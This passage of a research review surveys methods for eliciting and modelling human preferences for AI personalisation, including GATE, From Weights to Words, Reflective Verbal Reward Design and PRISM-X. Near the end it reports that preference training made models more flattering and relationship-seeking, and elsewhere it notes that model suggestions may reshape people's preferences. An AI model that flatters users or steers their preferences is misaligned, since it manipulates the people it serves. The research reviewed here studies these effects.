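A person may answer every question honestly and still describe their preferences wrongly. One participant in the GATE experiment wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information, though this could be chance. People also overestimated how fully they had described their preferences. Those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterward.

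Handa and colleagues asked people to rank OPEN's ten features by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices poorly, even when the team converted them into weights. People didn't necessarily misjudge their own preferences, though. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the team replaced its weights with a ranking, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next.

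Actual choices are ambiguous as well, because they don't reveal the reasons behind them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combine choices with statements to narrow down the reasons. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of many options and groups them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth. After each choice, the screen shows three preferences that the system has inferred from it, and the person corrects them. The system then looks for the weights θ that minimise

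misfit to the choices + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) · ‖θ − s‖²

where s contains the weights implied by the person's corrections. The λ term keeps all the weights small. With μ at 0, the system ignores what people say about themselves, and a larger μ pulls the weights closer to their statements.

About 450 people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and another group of about the same size chose between films. Some participants could only confirm or remove each inference, while others could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table compares the results with those of a model that used the same ten dimensions but learned only from choices. A positive rating means people preferred the profile that included their corrections.

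| Type of correction | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Rating of profile, dilemmas | Rating of profile, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

People clearly preferred the corrected film profiles even when the corrections had not improved the predictions. A person's approval of a summary of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

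The experiment also suggests how far to trust what people say. The team set μ to 2 during the study, but later found that the value that best predicted choices in the dilemmas was nearly always between 0.01 and 1. The accuracy figures in the table use the later settings. Corrections helped most after the first few choices, and less as choices accumulated.

The ten dimensions improved accuracy more than the corrections did. They raised it by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random combinations of the model's 4,096 features. However, the method may work less well for chatbot answers, where even 15 dimensions such as conciseness and depth captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. The team did not test the chatbot dimensions with people.

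### When a question creates the preference

Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can't say how deep the tread should be. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that a system should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Drawing on a distinction from economics, they note that shoppers usually know their budget, but may need to see examples before choosing a pattern and may need an explanation before choosing between two fabrics.

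One study asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features and could ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether people would have kept to that preference in a shop.

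The team also built a test in which language models advise simulated shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to elicit them in five turns of conversation. Each simulated shopper has one correct item, and learning about a feature always reveals the preference that fits it. Real shoppers can also end up wanting the wrong thing, which the test does not model.

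The best kind of question may change during a conversation. Participants in *When and How to Ask* (2026) mostly chose questions about general attributes early on and questions about particular items later. Their choices show which questions people like, but not whether those questions produce better predictions. The best approach may also depend on the person. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) suggests that reactions to being questioned vary more between people than between tasks, but only three people took part in its three-day follow-up.

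Helping someone form a preference is hard to separate from suggesting one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that eliciting and measuring preferences also helps to construct them. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect in the GATE experiment. On each test case, people who had answered questions said yes about as often as people who had written descriptions. But only about 30 people wrote descriptions for each task, so on a case where opinion was evenly split, the share saying yes would have had to shift by about 20 percentage points to be detectable. The comparison would also miss an effect if the questions pushed people in opposite directions and the shifts canceled out.

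*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) provides clearer evidence of influence. In its first study, 21 students watched a simulated character gather apples near other characters' orchards and explained whether its behaviour was respectful. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features each student was relying on and suggested others to consider. Finally, it asked about the example where its judgement was least certain. Several students said in interviews that the suggestions had made them revise their idea of respect.

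After the conversation, each student labelled 50 new examples. GPT-3.5 predicted these labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the guesses and suggestions. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare, and accuracy was 65% compared with 53%. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But everyone labelled the test examples after the conversation, so some of the gain could come from students adopting criteria that GPT-3.5 had suggested. To test whether the conversation changed people's preferences or helped them express the ones they already had, researchers could have people label the same examples before the conversation and again some weeks later.

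One safeguard is to let people say they don't mind. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes, for comparison, a simple interviewer that is instructed to leave out any preference the person doesn't feel strongly about. This won't help if a suggestion has already persuaded the person that they feel strongly.

### From one person's answers to a model for many

Most of these systems learn about one person to serve that person. A developer training a model for everyone could have a language model read each interview and label new comparisons as the interviewee would, then train a reward model on the labels from many interviews. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated labels, so this would cost very little. But a misunderstanding in one interview would affect every relevant label made from it, and collecting more labels from the same interview would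 not correct the error.

An interview is not always more efficient than ordinary labels either. In the study of respect, a small neural network trained on 30 of a student's own labels reached 59%, compared with 68% from the conversation. For the self-driving car, the network reached 79%, compared with 65% from the conversation. Giving 30 labels took an estimated seven or eight minutes, based on the time people spent on all 50, while the conversations took 16 to 18 minutes.

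Whether people's answers can be pooled depends on how much they agree. When Blair and colleagues trained one network on everyone's labels, it scored 48% on respect, no better than chance. On the self-driving car task it scored 77%, almost as high as the individual networks. They suggest keeping a separate reward model for each person and combining the rewards by an explicit rule, so that developers can decide openly how much weight a minority gets. They did not train an agent this way, and warn that consulting a language model about every action during training could be too expensive.

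*PRISM-X* tested another way to combine individual and shared preferences. The model receives a code for each person, which it learns from that person's ratings, as well as a generic code for people it doesn't know. Each comparison contributes to the training loss twice:

α · (DPO loss with the person's code) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with the generic code)

With α between 0 and 1, every label teaches the model something about one person and something about people in general.

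Two years after giving their ratings, the 530 participants talked to this model and three others without knowing which was which. They preferred this model to the original and to a model given a description of them in its prompt, but it was only marginally better than a model trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a shared model can learn which style suits which request. The participants' tastes may also have changed in two years.

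Some descriptions of people in the prompts contained only facts such as age and employment, while others added a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings. The two kinds produced nearly the same results.

Training on preferences also made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in conversations of a few minutes, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. In a survey, the participants favoured systems that ask for their preferences over systems that infer them from chat history or personal details.

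All the participants came from the group whose ratings trained the models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would suit new people. The models were also trained on ratings of finished answers rather than interviews. None of these studies has trained a general-purpose model on preferences gathered in interviews and tested it with people who were not interviewed.
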